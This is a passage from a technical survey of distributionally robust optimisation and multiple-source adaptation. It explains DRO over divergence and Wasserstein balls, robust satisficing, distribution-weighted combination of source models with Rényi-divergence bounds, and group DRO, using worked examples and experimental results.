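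A fixed radius also has a statistical cost, which depends on the divergence. Suppose f(t) grows like t to the power k, with k above 1. A smaller k makes large density ratios cheaper and the ball bigger. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for bounded losses and a fixed class of models, the gap between the trained model's worst-case risk and the lowest possible worst-case risk shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}$$

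up to logarithmic factors. They also prove lower bounds with the same rate, so no training method can improve on it for every source distribution. For k = 2, which includes the chi-square divergence, halving the gap takes about four times as much data. For k = 1.5 it takes eight times as much, and for k = 1.25 it takes 32 times as much.

The extra data are necessary because rare events can dominate the worst case. Up to a factor that depends on the radius, an event with source probability 0.001 can have a probability of about 0.03 under a distribution in the ball when k = 2, and about 0.1 when k = 1.5, yet a sample of 1,000 from the source may well not include the event. The bounds are for the most difficult source distributions, but for a given source, under smoothness conditions, the model's parameters still converge at the usual rate of n to the power −1/2.

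### The cost of a wrong radius

Worst-case risk describes the ball, whereas a user cares about one target, which may be outside it. Li and colleagues, in their paper of August 2026, bound the excess loss on a given target for DRO over a Wasserstein ball. With high probability it is at most

$$L\inf_{Q\in B_r}W(Q,T)\;+\;\Lambda_r\;+\;(J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{sampling error}$$

The first term depends on the distance from the target T to the nearest member of the ball, so it is zero once the ball contains the target. Λ_r is the added loss from guarding against every distribution in the ball. It is the worst-case loss in the ball of the model that is best on the source, minus that model's source loss, so it grows with the radius. J_S and J_T are the lowest losses achievable on source and target, and no training method can change the difference between them. The sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2),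 even when the data have many dimensions.

The proof requires the loss to be bounded and Lipschitz. Logistic loss meets both conditions on bounded inputs, but 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz because it jumps when a prediction changes.

While the target is outside the ball, a larger radius reduces the first term and raises the second. Λ_r rises by at most L times the radius, so the first term plus this rise never exceeds L times the distance from source to target, which is the corresponding term for ERM. It is lower only if the loss of the source's best model grows at a rate below L inside the ball. Once the target is inside the ball, increasing the radius further never lowers the bound.

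Li and colleagues give an example in which DRO does no better than ERM. Every source observation z equals 1, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. ERM and DRO both choose x = 1 for any radius below 1, and the first two terms of DRO's bound add up to no less than ERM's.

They compare DRO with a newer method, robust satisficing, which has no ball. The user sets an acceptable training loss τ, and the method finds the decision with the smallest k for which

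$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\tau+k\,W(Q,\text{sample})\quad\text{for every distribution }Q$$

The corresponding bound on target error replaces the first two terms with k times the full distance from source to target, plus the extra training loss that the user accepts. k is never larger than L. If the user accepts a loss of 0.6 in the example, robust satisficing chooses x = 0.4, for which k is 0.4. When every target observation equals 4, the loss is 3 for ERM and DRO but 0.6 for robust satisficing. With no shift, however, the loss is zero for ERM and DRO but still 0.6 for robust satisficing.

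Which method has the better bound depends on what the user knows about the shift. Suppose first that the user knows the distance to the target but not the direction. DRO can use that distance as its radius, which removes the first term from its bound. Li and colleagues set τ for robust satisficing to the worst loss that ERM's decision would have in the same ball. Caution then adds about the same amount to both bounds, but the robust satisficing bound keeps a term of k times the distance, so DRO has the better bound.

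If the direction is known and the distance is a guess, robust satisficing has the better bound, up to sampling error, when the guess is far too low (at most 1 − k/L times the true distance). When the guess is correct or too high, the theory does not settle the comparison. These results rank upper bounds, and actual losses can rank differently.

Li and colleagues compared the methods' actual costs in simulations. In one simulation, ten stores order stock before they know demand, at 5, 10 or 20 per unit, and pay 30 per unit for emergency orders afterwards. Demand then rose in a known direction, but the size of the rise had to be guessed. When the guess was too low, DRO and robust satisficing generally cost less than ERM, and robust satisficing did best when the guess was much too low. When the guess was too high and advance stock cost 5 per unit, DRO's orders were so large that its total cost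 was well above ERM's. At 20 per unit, DRO's orders were more cautious, and it could do better than robust satisficing.

In another simulation, a seller had to choose stock levels for two products. Li and colleagues had to limit the ball to normal distributions with shifted means, because Wasserstein DRO over an unrestricted ball gives the same stock levels as ERM. The steepest rate at which the seller's loss can rise depends on the cost of a shortage and is the same whatever stock levels the seller chooses, so the worst case adds the same amount to the loss for every choice and leaves their ranking unchanged.

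### Why robust classifiers can match ordinary ones

Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for classification with f-divergence balls. With 0-1 loss, a classifier with a higher source error also has a higher worst-case error, until the worst-case error reaches 1, so minimising one minimises the other. The theorem holds for both the training sample and the full source distribution.

Every example has a loss of either 0 or 1, so the worst distribution increases the weight of the misclassified examples by an amount that depends only on their share of the source. If an example's weight can be at most 3 times its source weight, any classifier with source error e has a worst-case error of min(1, 3e), wherever its mistakes occur.

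Suppose a second model in the four-cell example has an error rate of 0.06 in each of A, B and C. Its source error is 0.06 and its worst-case error is 0.18, compared with 0.051 and 0.153 for the original model. DRO therefore selects the original model, as ERM would. But on the near target, the original model has an error of 0.113 and the second 0.06. If the set allowed only the proportions of the cells to change, the worst-case error would be 0.125 for the original model and 0.06 for the second, and DRO would select the second.

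In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for 0-1 loss, such as logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for this case:

- If the model class contains every possible function and the source distribution is known, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the source. This applies to common losses, including logistic and cross-entropy loss.
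- With finite data and a limited model class that outputs a single number, any stationary point of DRO, where its gradient vanishes, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. A steeper loss grows faster on examples the model already gets badly wrong, as exponential loss does compared with logistic loss.

The second theorem means that f-divergence DRO can make a classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, without making its error rate more robust. But in regression, training and testing usually use the same loss, so a steeper loss can improve robustness, although outliers remain a problem.

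Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the 0-1 loss and to a set that contains too many distributions. The theorems do not show that DRO and ERM always produce the same classifier. In a limited model class, a steeper loss can move the decision boundary. The new boundary may happen to suit the target better, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### An experiment with a growing shift

Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on 60,000 images, of which between 0 and 10% were typed digits in various fonts and the rest were handwritten. The target consisted entirely of typed digits, so it moves further from the source as the share of typed digits in the training data falls. The classifiers were linear models on features from LeNet, a small early image network. For DRO, they used a chi-square ball with a radius of 100 on the scale used above, which is 50 on their scale.

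If typed and handwritten images do not overlap, the target's chi-square divergence from the source is one divided by the typed share, minus one.

| Typed share of training data | Target's divergence | ERM error on typed digits | DRO error on typed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2.1% | 0.61% |
| 1.67% | 59 | 5.07% | 3.82% |
| 1% | 99 | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 0.17% | 599 | 11.05% | 9.48% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 12.14% | 10.4% |
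| 0 | infinite | 17.35% | 16.78% |

DRO reduced the error by 71% with the largest share of typed digits, by about 14% with shares between 0.1% and 1%, and by 3% with no typed digits. The 3% reduction is small enough that it could be due to chance, since the paper reports no error bars. On handwritten digits, DRO raised the error by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the error stayed below 1%.

The results differed greatly between digits. When typed digits made up 0.17% of the training data, DRO reduced the error on the digit 9 from 19% to 10.83%. With no typed digits in training, it reduced the error on 9 from 30.12% to 25.98% but raised the error on 6 from 35.63% to 38.39%.

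The target is inside the ball only in the first three rows. Even there, the guarantee covers logistic loss, and the theorems of Hu and colleagues show why it need not carry over to the error rate. In the last row no f-divergence guarantee applies, yet both models classify more than 80% of typed digits correctly because typed and handwritten digits look alike in the learned features. An f-divergence does not measure this similarity.

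In a separate simulation, Duchi and Namkoong changed the labels instead, by training linear classifiers on 100 examples with five features and then rotating the true boundary by up to 180 degrees. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the model trained on the largest ball had the lowest loss under large rotations. They used hinge loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. At 180 degrees nearly every label has flipped, so a model can have a lower loss simply because it is less confident in its wrong answers.

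### Smaller sets of more plausible shifts

Reducing the ball's radius makes robust optimisation less conservative but may exclude the target distribution. An alternative is a set that allows large shifts but excludes implausible ones. Known groups, class proportions or causal structure can define such a set. Two other proposals need none of this information. One allows only the input distribution to shift, and the other requires the target distribution to be diverse.

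Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, take the first route with a method they call marginal DRO. The set contains every covariate shift whose input distribution makes up at least a share α of the source inputs. The dual is the one for the capped ratio, with c = 1/α, except that it uses the average loss at each input:

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-\eta\big)_+\Big]\Big\}$$

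In the four-cell example with α = 1/3, this calculation gave 0.125 instead of 0.153. The marginal figure is never higher than the joint-shift figure, and the two are equal when each input has only one possible label.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression problem. In it, 85% of the data lie to the right of zero and are very noisy, while the other 15% lie to the left and have no noise. The best slopes for the two sides have opposite signs, and the model must be a single line through the origin. ERM fits the right side, with an average absolute error of about 0.80 there and 1 on the left. Joint DRO gives most weight to points on the right that happened to have large noise, which no line can predict. Marginal DRO averages out the noise, so it gives weight to the left side and finds a line that does reasonably well on both.

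The average loss at each input is difficult to estimate. If several people can label every input, the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs or the number of labels per input, whichever is smaller. Most datasets have one label per input. For these, Duchi and colleagues require the weights to vary smoothly across inputs, so that the method cannot single out random errors. Their guarantee then weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features, halving the error requires about 2,000 times as much data, even under the fastest version of the rate. They report much better results in practice and suspect that the bound is too cautious.

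Marginal DRO assumes covariate shift, which unmeasured factors can violate. For example, in predicting reoffending from the type of crime, income or location may affect the outcome and differ between groups. An extension of the method handles such cases but gives a looser bound. The uncertainty set still contains only reweightings of the source, so it does not include the far target.

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, drop the requirement that the target be close to the source. They fix a domain of possible inputs and consider every distribution on it whose entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, is within γ of the maximum. This set is the KL ball of radius γ around the uniform distribution. If the domain consists of the four cells, all of equal size, the near target's entropy is 0.30 below the maximum and the far target's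 is 0.58 below, so a moderate γ covers both.

Their first theorem concerns classifiers that reach a given error, below one half, on their training distribution. If nothing else is known about the classifier, training on the uniform distribution gives the lowest worst-case error over the set for any γ. Under any other training distribution, the same error could cover a larger part of the domain, because the mistakes could fall where training inputs are sparse. The theorem does not account for sampling error or any tendency of the model to generalise sensibly.

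Their second theorem bounds the worst-case error through u, the classifier's error on the uniform distribution. In simplified form the bound is

$$\min\left\{\frac{\gamma+\log 2}{-\log u},\;\;u+\sqrt{\gamma/2}\right\}$$

For the original model in the four-cell example, u lies between 0.09 and 0.34, depending on the unknown error in D. Without labels from D, one has to use 0.34, and with γ = 0.58 the bound is 0.88. If labels showed that the error rate in D was 0.10, u would be 0.115 and the bound would fall to 0.59. The far target's actual error would then be 0.135, but the bound is higher because it also covers every other target that is at least as diverse.

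When the training data are not uniform, Loukas and colleagues suggest weighting each example by the inverse of its estimated density, with a cap on the weights. They found that this can improve on ERM when the density estimate is reasonably good. Like importance weighting, this method does not help with D.

High-dimensional inputs are a further obstacle, because the bound stays below 1 only if u is less than e^(−γ), and entropy gaps add up across independent features. With ten independent features, each with the far target's gap of 0.58, the error on the uniform distribution would have to be below about 0.3%.

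## Combining source models when the target may be a mixture of sources

With several sources, the uncertainty set can be the set of all their mixtures, which needs no radius. This suits a target population that consists of known groups in unknown proportions. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives the example of speech recognition, where each group of speakers has its own acoustic model and the developer needs one recogniser for everybody.

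Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, consider k sources with input distributions Q₁, …, Q_k. Each source has a predictor h_i whose loss on that source is at most ε. The target is a mixture of the sources in which source i has weight μ_i, and the task is to combine the k predictors into one that has a low loss on the target.

Source models can be combined without retraining on pooled data, which helps when the data can't be shared. Hospitals, for example, may be free to share a model but not the patient records behind it, as Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*. Anyone who has all the labelled data can instead train a single model for the worst-case mixture of sources.

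The theory assumes only that a predictor's loss away from its own source never exceeds some maximum M. This caution is reasonable because a predictor can do much worse on data from other sources. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset correctly classified 99.2% of MNIST test images but only 15.7% of house numbers photographed from the street.

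### Why a fixed average can fail

Averaging predictors' outputs with fixed weights, the obvious way to combine them, can fail even when each predictor is perfect on its own source. Hoffman and colleagues give an example with two points, a and b. One source produces only a, with the label 0, and its predictor always outputs 0. The other produces only b, with the label 1, and its predictor always outputs 1.

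Suppose the target contains a and b in equal proportions. An average that gives weight w to the second predictor outputs w everywhere. Its absolute error is w at a and 1 − w at b, so its loss on the target is one half for every w. With squared loss, the best weight is w = 0.5, which still gives a loss of one quarter. Knowing the target's proportions does not help, because the average still uses the same weights at both points.

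The worst-case loss of a fixed average of source models can grow with the number of sources. If each of k sources produces a single point with its own label, any fixed average has a cross-entropy loss of at least log k on some mixture. A predictor that ignored its input and gave all k labels equal probability would do as well in the worst case.

### The distribution-weighted rule

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the input. If the mixture weights μ_i are known, the distribution-weighted rule is

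$$h_\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\mu_i Q_i(x)}{Q_\mu(x)}\,h_i(x),\qquad Q_\mu(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mu_j Q_j(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that the input x came from source i. In the two-point example, a can only have come from the first source, so the rule outputs 0 at a. It outputs 1 at b, and its loss is zero on every mixture.

The two hospitals from the four-cell example overlap more. The first hospital's inputs fall in A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second's fall in B, C and D with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the target draws equally on both, the first hospital's model gets all the weight in A, 55% in B, 29% in C and none in D.

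The proof that the loss is at most ε takes one line. Let f be the labelling function, which the sources and the target share, and let L be the loss:

$$\sum_x Q_\mu(x)\,L\Big(\sum_i\frac{\mu_iQ_i(x)}{Q_\mu(x)}h_i(x),\,f(x)\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i\mu_i\sum_x Q_i(x)\,L\big(h_i(x),f(x)\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

The left side is the loss of the rule on the target. The first inequality holds for any convex loss, such as squared, absolute or cross-entropy loss, because the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Q_μ(x) then cancels, leaving the average of the predictors' losses on their own sources, each of which is at most ε. For error rates, one can pick a single predictor at random, using the averaging weights as probabilities, and the same bound holds for the expected error.

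But the weights have to match the target. Suppose an adult clinic sees only adults, while a children's clinic sees 90% children and 10% adults. The adult clinic's model is right on every adult and wrong on every child, and the children's clinic's model is right on every child and wrong on every adult, so their errors on their own sources are 0 and 0.1. A user who expects 90% of the target to come from the children's clinic gives that clinic a weight of 0.9 and the adult clinic 0.1. For an adult patient, the children's clinic's model then gets a weight of 0.09/0.19, or 47%. The target error is 0.09 if the user's expectation is right, but 0.47 if the target turns out to be the adult clinic alone.

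### When the mixture weights are unknown

One fixed set of weights can nevertheless work for every mixture. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved this in an earlier paper, for a rule that uses weights z_i of its own in place of the target's unknown μ_i:

$$h_{z,\eta}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{z_iQ_i(x)+\eta\,U(x)/k}{\sum_j z_jQ_j(x)+\eta\,U(x)}\,h_i(x)$$

Here U is the uniform distribution and η is a small positive number. The extra term keeps the denominator above zero, so the loss changes continuously with z. For any δ > 0, some choice of η and z gives a loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture of the sources.

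The proof relies on the fact that the loss on a mixture is an average of the losses on the sources, so the worst mixture is always a single source. It is therefore enough to find weights for which no source has a loss much above the rest. Write R_i for the loss of the rule on source i, and consider the map

$$z_i\;\longmapsto\;\frac{z_iR_i+\eta'/k}{\sum_j z_jR_j+\eta'}$$

where η′ is another small positive number. Apart from the small correction, this map raises the weight of any source whose loss is above the weighted average. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map of this kind leaves some set of weights unchanged. At that point, rearranging the equation shows that every R_i is at most the weighted average plus η′. The argument for known weights, applied to the mixture with weights z, shows that the average itself is at most ε + ηM. So no source has a loss above ε + ηM + η′,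 and setting η = δ/2M and η′ = δ/2 gives ε + δ.

For the two clinics, such weights give the children's clinic a tiny but positive share. The adult model then gets nearly all the weight for an adult, and the children's model still gets nearly all the weight for a child because the adult clinic never sees children. The error is close to zero on every mixture.

The theorem shows that good weights exist but not how to find them. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, note that general methods for finding such a fixed point can take exponentially many steps in the number of sources. They instead minimise the gap between the largest source loss and the weighted average of the source losses. For squared loss, they write this gap in terms of differences between convex functions. Each step of the minimisation replaces the subtracted function with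 its tangent, which leaves a convex problem that standard software can solve. Hoffman and colleagues later did the same for cross-entropy loss.

The search may stop at a suboptimal point, but the user can tell because the smallest possible gap is close to zero. A search that stops at a gap of 0.03 still gives a guarantee of ε + ηM + 0.03. In simulations, the gap approached zero from every starting point Hoffman and colleagues tried.

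A user can also skip the search and give all sources equal weight. Mansour and colleagues prove that the loss on any mixture is then at most the sum of the source losses. With ten sources and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.5, compared with about 0.05 for the best weights.

### Targets outside the mixtures

A real target is seldom an exact mixture of the sources. To extend the guarantee, Mansour and colleagues compare the target T with its nearest mixture Q. Write L(x) for the loss of the combined predictor at x, and choose any α above 1. Multiplying and dividing each term of the target loss by the same power of Q(x), and then applying Hölder's inequality, gives

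$$\sum_x\frac{T(x)}{Q(x)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}}\,Q(x)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}L(x)\;\le\;\Big[\sum_x\frac{T(x)^{\alpha}}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac1\alpha}\Big[\sum_xQ(x)\,L(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}$$

The first bracket depends only on the two distributions. Raised to the power 1/(α − 1) instead of 1/α, it is the exponential of the Rényi divergence, which they write as d:

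$$d_\alpha(T\,\|\,Q)=\Big[\sum_x\frac{T(x)^{\alpha}}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\Big]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

In the second bracket, L(x) is at most M, so its power α/(α − 1) is at most M^(1/(α−1)) times L(x). The sum is then the loss on the mixture, which is at most ε, times that constant. Putting the two together,

$$\text{target loss}\;\le\;(d\,\varepsilon)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}\,M^{\frac1\alpha}$$

If the weights come from the search instead of from knowledge of the target, ε + δ replaces ε.

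d equals 1 when the target is a mixture of the sources and grows as the target moves away from such mixtures. For α = 2, d is the average squared density ratio, which is the factor by which the effective sample size shrinks. As α goes to infinity, d becomes the largest density ratio and the bound becomes d times ε. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.05 and M = 1.

| d | α = 2 | α = 5 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
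| 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At d = 20, the bound is vacuous for every α. Larger values of α look better in the table, but for a given target, d also rises with α, so the best α depends on the target.

If the target puts any probability where no source does, d is infinite, as it was for the far target when there was only one hospital. With the second hospital added, the mixture nearest the far target is that hospital alone, and the largest density ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, in cell D. If the second hospital's model has an error of 0.05 at that hospital, its error on the far target is at most 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.07, and it reaches 0.07 if all its mistakes are in D.

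This depends on the second hospital seeing plenty of inputs in D. If only 3.5% of its inputs fell there, with the rest split equally between B and C, the largest ratio would be 20 and the bound for α → ∞ would be vacuous. With α = 2 the bound would be 0.84. A model's error on the far target can be at most 0.71, which occurs when the model is always wrong in D.

d multiplies across independent features, as the average squared ratio does. With ten such features, d per feature must stay below 1.35 for the product to stay below 20.

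### A lower bound that nearly matches

A cleverer proof could not improve the bound much. Mansour and colleagues show this for 0-1 loss by constructing a bad target for any predictor with error ε on a source Q. They multiply the probability of every misclassified input by the same factor r, and shrink the probability of all other inputs to compensate. With

$$r=\Big[\frac{d^{\,\alpha-1}-1}{\varepsilon}\Big]^{\frac1\alpha}$$

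the new distribution is within d of the source, and the predictor's error on it is rε. The construction requires r to be at least 1, and it also requires rε to be at most 1, since no error rate can be higher.

For ε = 0.05, α = 2 and d = 5, r is 8.9 and the error on the bad target is 0.45, compared with an upper bound of 0.50. For d = 10 the figures are 0.67 and 0.71. The two bounds differ by a factor of

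$$\Big[1-d^{-(\alpha-1)}\Big]^{\frac1\alpha}$$

which approaches 1 as the target moves away. All the sources are identical in this construction, and so are their predictors, so no way of combining them would help.

A bound based only on ε and d therefore can't be much smaller than this. The error on a particular target can still be much lower, because there is no reason to expect a real shift to favour exactly the inputs that the model gets wrong. Getting a tighter bound for that target requires knowing where the model makes mistakes, for instance from error rates by cell.

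### What happens when the densities are estimates

In practice the rule uses estimates of the source densities, and the errors in these estimates enter the bound twice. The predictors are accurate on the true sources, so moving to the estimated sources multiplies the bound by one factor, and moving from the estimated mixture to the target multiplies it by another. If every estimate is between half and twice the true density, the loss on a mixture can be up to 4ε, or 0.2 for ε = 0.05.

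Both factors must also be finite, so the target must lie within the support of the estimated sources, and each estimated source must lie within the support of the true one. Hoffman and colleagues say that common estimators, such as kernel density estimates and simple language models, satisfy these conditions. But a Gaussian kernel gives some probability to every possible input. This makes the distance from the target to the estimates finite even for the far target with one hospital, but it doesn't close the gap in support. The distance from the estimate to the true source becomes infinite instead, because the true source never produces D.

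Cortes and colleagues replace the density estimates with probabilities from a classifier, which they train on unlabelled inputs from all the sources to predict which source an input came from. These probabilities are enough because the rule depends only on the ratios between the source densities. In one of their simulations, kernel estimates from 1,000 examples were wrong about which of two sources had the higher density around zero, where the labels depended on that ordering. The classifier version reached about 100% accuracy.

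They also prove bounds for both versions when the target is a mixture. Ignoring estimation errors, the bound for the classifier version is proportional to kε, and the bound for the version with kernel estimates is proportional to ε^(1/4) when M = 1. With three sources and ε = 0.05, these terms are 0.15 and 0.47. Cortes and colleagues conclude that the classifier has the better guarantee, but with ten or more sources and the same ε, kε is larger. Their stronger argument is that the classifier learns from the whole sample, while each density estimate uses only the data from one source.

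A drawback of the classifier for distant targets is that its probabilities add up to 1 even for inputs unlike anything in the sources. Density estimates would all be low for such inputs, which can serve as a warning.

### Sources that label differently

So far all sources have shared one labelling function. Mansour and colleagues let each source have its own, provided that this function has a loss of at most β against the target's labels on target inputs. With k sources, the bound then rises by kβ, so ten sources and β = 0.02 add 0.2. The sources' labelling functions may differ from the target's by any amount on inputs that never occur in the target, but measuring β requires target labels.

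Hoffman and colleagues allow labels to be random and to have different probabilities in each source. Their bound replaces ε with a larger number, ε_T, which depends on how far the target's label probabilities are from each source's. As α goes to infinity, ε_T approaches ε times the largest ratio of target to source label probabilities. In the clinic example, under label shift, the probability of influenza in a patient without a cough rises from 0.65% in the source to 5.1% in the target, a factor of 7.8. The rule that never diagnoses influenza has a source error of 0.05, so ε_T is 0.39 before counting the change in how many patients cough.

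Hoffman and colleagues prove an apparently much stronger result for predictors that output a probability for each label. If the weights depend on the joint density of the input and label, the loss is at most ε + δ on every mixture, even when the sources disagree about labels. However, the rule can meet this bound without helping the user choose a label. If one source always gives an input the label 0 and another always gives it the label 1, the rule assigns probability 1 to both labels, so its loss is zero whichever label occurs.

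Rescaling the outputs to sum to 1 gives each label a probability of one half. Hoffman and colleagues prove that with k sources that disagree in this way, the rescaled rule can have a loss of at least log k, no better than a fixed average. They recover the ε + δ guarantee for rescaled outputs if the sources agree on label probabilities and every source gives every input-label pair some minimum probability. The two-point example violates that condition. When labels differ, they recommend weights based on the input density alone, which reintroduces ε_T.

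### Experiments on mixtures

Hoffman and colleagues tested the rule on three digit datasets: MNIST, the USPS collection of scanned digits, and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. They trained one small convolutional network on each dataset and used 200 labelled images per dataset to choose the weights. Cortes and colleagues repeated the test with their classifier version. The seven test sets were the three individual datasets, each pair combined, and all three together.

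| Predictor | Lowest accuracy on any test set | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN network alone | 65.6% | 78.8% |
| Equal average of the three networks | 75.7% | 84.0% |
| One network trained on all the data | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Distribution-weighted, density estimates | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| Distribution-weighted, source classifier | 92.3% | 95.4% |

The weighted rule matched a network trained on the pooled data, even though the rule had no access to that data. The margin between the rule's two versions is harder to interpret, because Cortes and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images per dataset to choose the weights and took the density figures from the earlier paper.

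The results on product reviews are less consistent. The task was to predict ratings for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, with one source for each. On an equal mixture of all four, Hoffman and colleagues report a mean squared error of 1.61 for the weighted rule and 1.74 for the equal average. When Cortes and colleagues compared the two using kernel density estimates, both rules had an error of 1.65, and on DVDs alone the weighted rule was worse, at 1.88 against 1.75. The classifier version had an error of 1.59 on the full mixture. The weighted rule's benefit seems to depend heavily on how good the weights are.

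### Experiments outside the mixtures

Those experiments do not test the Rényi bound, because every target was a source or a mixture of sources. Mansour and colleagues did test it, first on simulated data. They centred four normal distributions with unit variance on the corners of a square, one in each quadrant of the plane. One source was an equal mixture of three of them, the other an equal mixture of a different three, and the target an equal mixture of all four. The label was positive in two opposite quadrants and negative in the other two. They drew 5,000 points from each distribution and repeated the experiment 100 times.

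No mixture of the two sources equals the target, because every mixture gives too much weight to the two corners that the sources share. But the equal mixture gives every input at least two-thirds of its target density, so the largest ratio of target density to mixture density is 1.5 and the bound is 1.5ε.

The source predictors were linear classifiers, and each misclassified every point in at least one quadrant. By symmetry, each quadrant holds a quarter of the target, so neither predictor alone could have a target error below 25%. The weighted rule avoids this limit by relying on different predictors in different quadrants. As the weights shifted from one source to the other, the rule's squared error rose and fell with the divergence, as the bound suggests.

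They then tested a larger shift with the product reviews. Each of the two sources was a single category with 1,000 training reviews, and the target was an equal mixture of the other two categories. For instance, predictors for books and DVDs had to rate electronics and kitchenware. The weighted rule could achieve a clearly lower squared error than either source predictor. Since its weights came from language models of the two source categories, this suggests that similarity of wording is a useful guide to which predictor to trust. The result gives no error guarantee for electronics, because the bound would require the true density ratio between reviews of electronics and reviews of books or DVDs, and a review that mentions a battery charger may have almost no probability under either source.

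## Training for the worst source group

If the labelled data from all the sources are in one place, group DRO can train a single model for the worst mixture of the sources. The groups can be hospitals, dialects or even classes, as long as every training example has a group label. The model doesn't need that label when it makes predictions.

With m groups, and with R_g(θ) as the risk of model θ on group g, the problem is

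$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,R_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1$$

The usual algorithm comes from Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang (2020). Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use a version of it for language models. It keeps one weight per group and works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights, or with each group's share of the training data.
2. Draw a batch of examples from every group and compute the group's average loss.
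3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose three groups have risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and the step size is 1. One update changes the weights from a third each to 0.300, 0.315 and 0.385. If the risks stayed the same, ten updates would change them to 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82. But the extra weight makes the model improve on the third group, which slows the rise in that group's weight. With a convex loss, the process moves toward a point where every group that still has weight has the same risk and no other group has a higher risk.

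Group DRO can reduce the loss on the worst group while increasing it on the others. Suppose all inputs are identical, 90% of the training data come from a group with the label 0, and the other 10% come from a group with the label 1. The model outputs a single number, and the loss is squared error. ERM outputs 0.1, with a loss of 0.01 on the large group and 0.81 on the small one. Group DRO outputs 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on both. If the small group makes up a share p of the target, ERM's average loss on the target is 0.01 + 0.8p, while group DRO's is always 0.25. Group DRO is therefore better only when p is above 30%.

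No single model can do better on both groups here, because the inputs carry no information about the group. When they do, a single classifier may be an unnecessary restriction. In *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Jeong, Kahng and Kim criticise group DRO on these grounds for sources that differ substantially, and propose using several experts instead.

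### The worst mixture is a single group

As with combined source models, the risk on a mixture is an average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

$$\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)\;\le\;\sum_g q_g\,\max_h R_h(\theta)\;=\;\max_h R_h(\theta)$$

The highest risk over all mixtures of the groups equals the risk on the worst group, and is reached when all the weight is on that group. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, conclude that minimising the worst-case risk over mixtures is the same problem as minimising it over the individual groups. A model with group risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 has a risk of at most 0.30 on any mixture of the groups, whatever the proportions.

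Training for the worst group still uses the other groups. In the two-label example, training on the small group alone would give an output of 1 and a loss of 1 on the large group. Ordinary training with equal weights on both groups would produce the best model, and the algorithm has to find those weights.

The guarantee assumes neither covariate shift nor label shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) points out that group DRO can protect against any change in inputs and labels that occurs between the training groups. But this is a narrow set of shifts, with at most one direction of change per group, regardless of how many features the inputs have.

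The guarantee does not cover targets outside that set. In the four-cell example, cell D makes up none of the first hospital's inputs and half of the second's, so no mixture of the two has more than 0.5 of its mass in D. The far target has 0.7 there, so it lies outside the set. A target can also lie outside because it resembles only part of one group. Suppose the group with a risk of 0.30 contains a subgroup, 30% of its members, on which the model is always wrong. A target made up of that subgroup has an error of 100%.

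The proof also concerns true group risks, which have to be estimated. With three groups and 1,000 held-out examples from each, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that every group's error is at most 0.045 above its observed rate. An observed worst-group error of 0.30 then supports a bound of 0.345 on the error for any mixture of the groups. If the worst group has only 100 held-out examples, its margin is 0.143 and the bound rises to 0.443. Small groups often have the highest error, so the guarantee tends to depend on the group with the least data.

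### Slightly negative weights

Krueger and colleagues tried to reach targets beyond the mixtures by letting the weights go below zero while still summing to 1. They call the method risk extrapolation. If no weight may be lower than λ_min, the worst case gives every group λ_min and puts everything that remains on the worst group:

$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\,\max_g R_g(\theta)\;+\;\lambda_{\min}\sum_{g}R_g(\theta)$$

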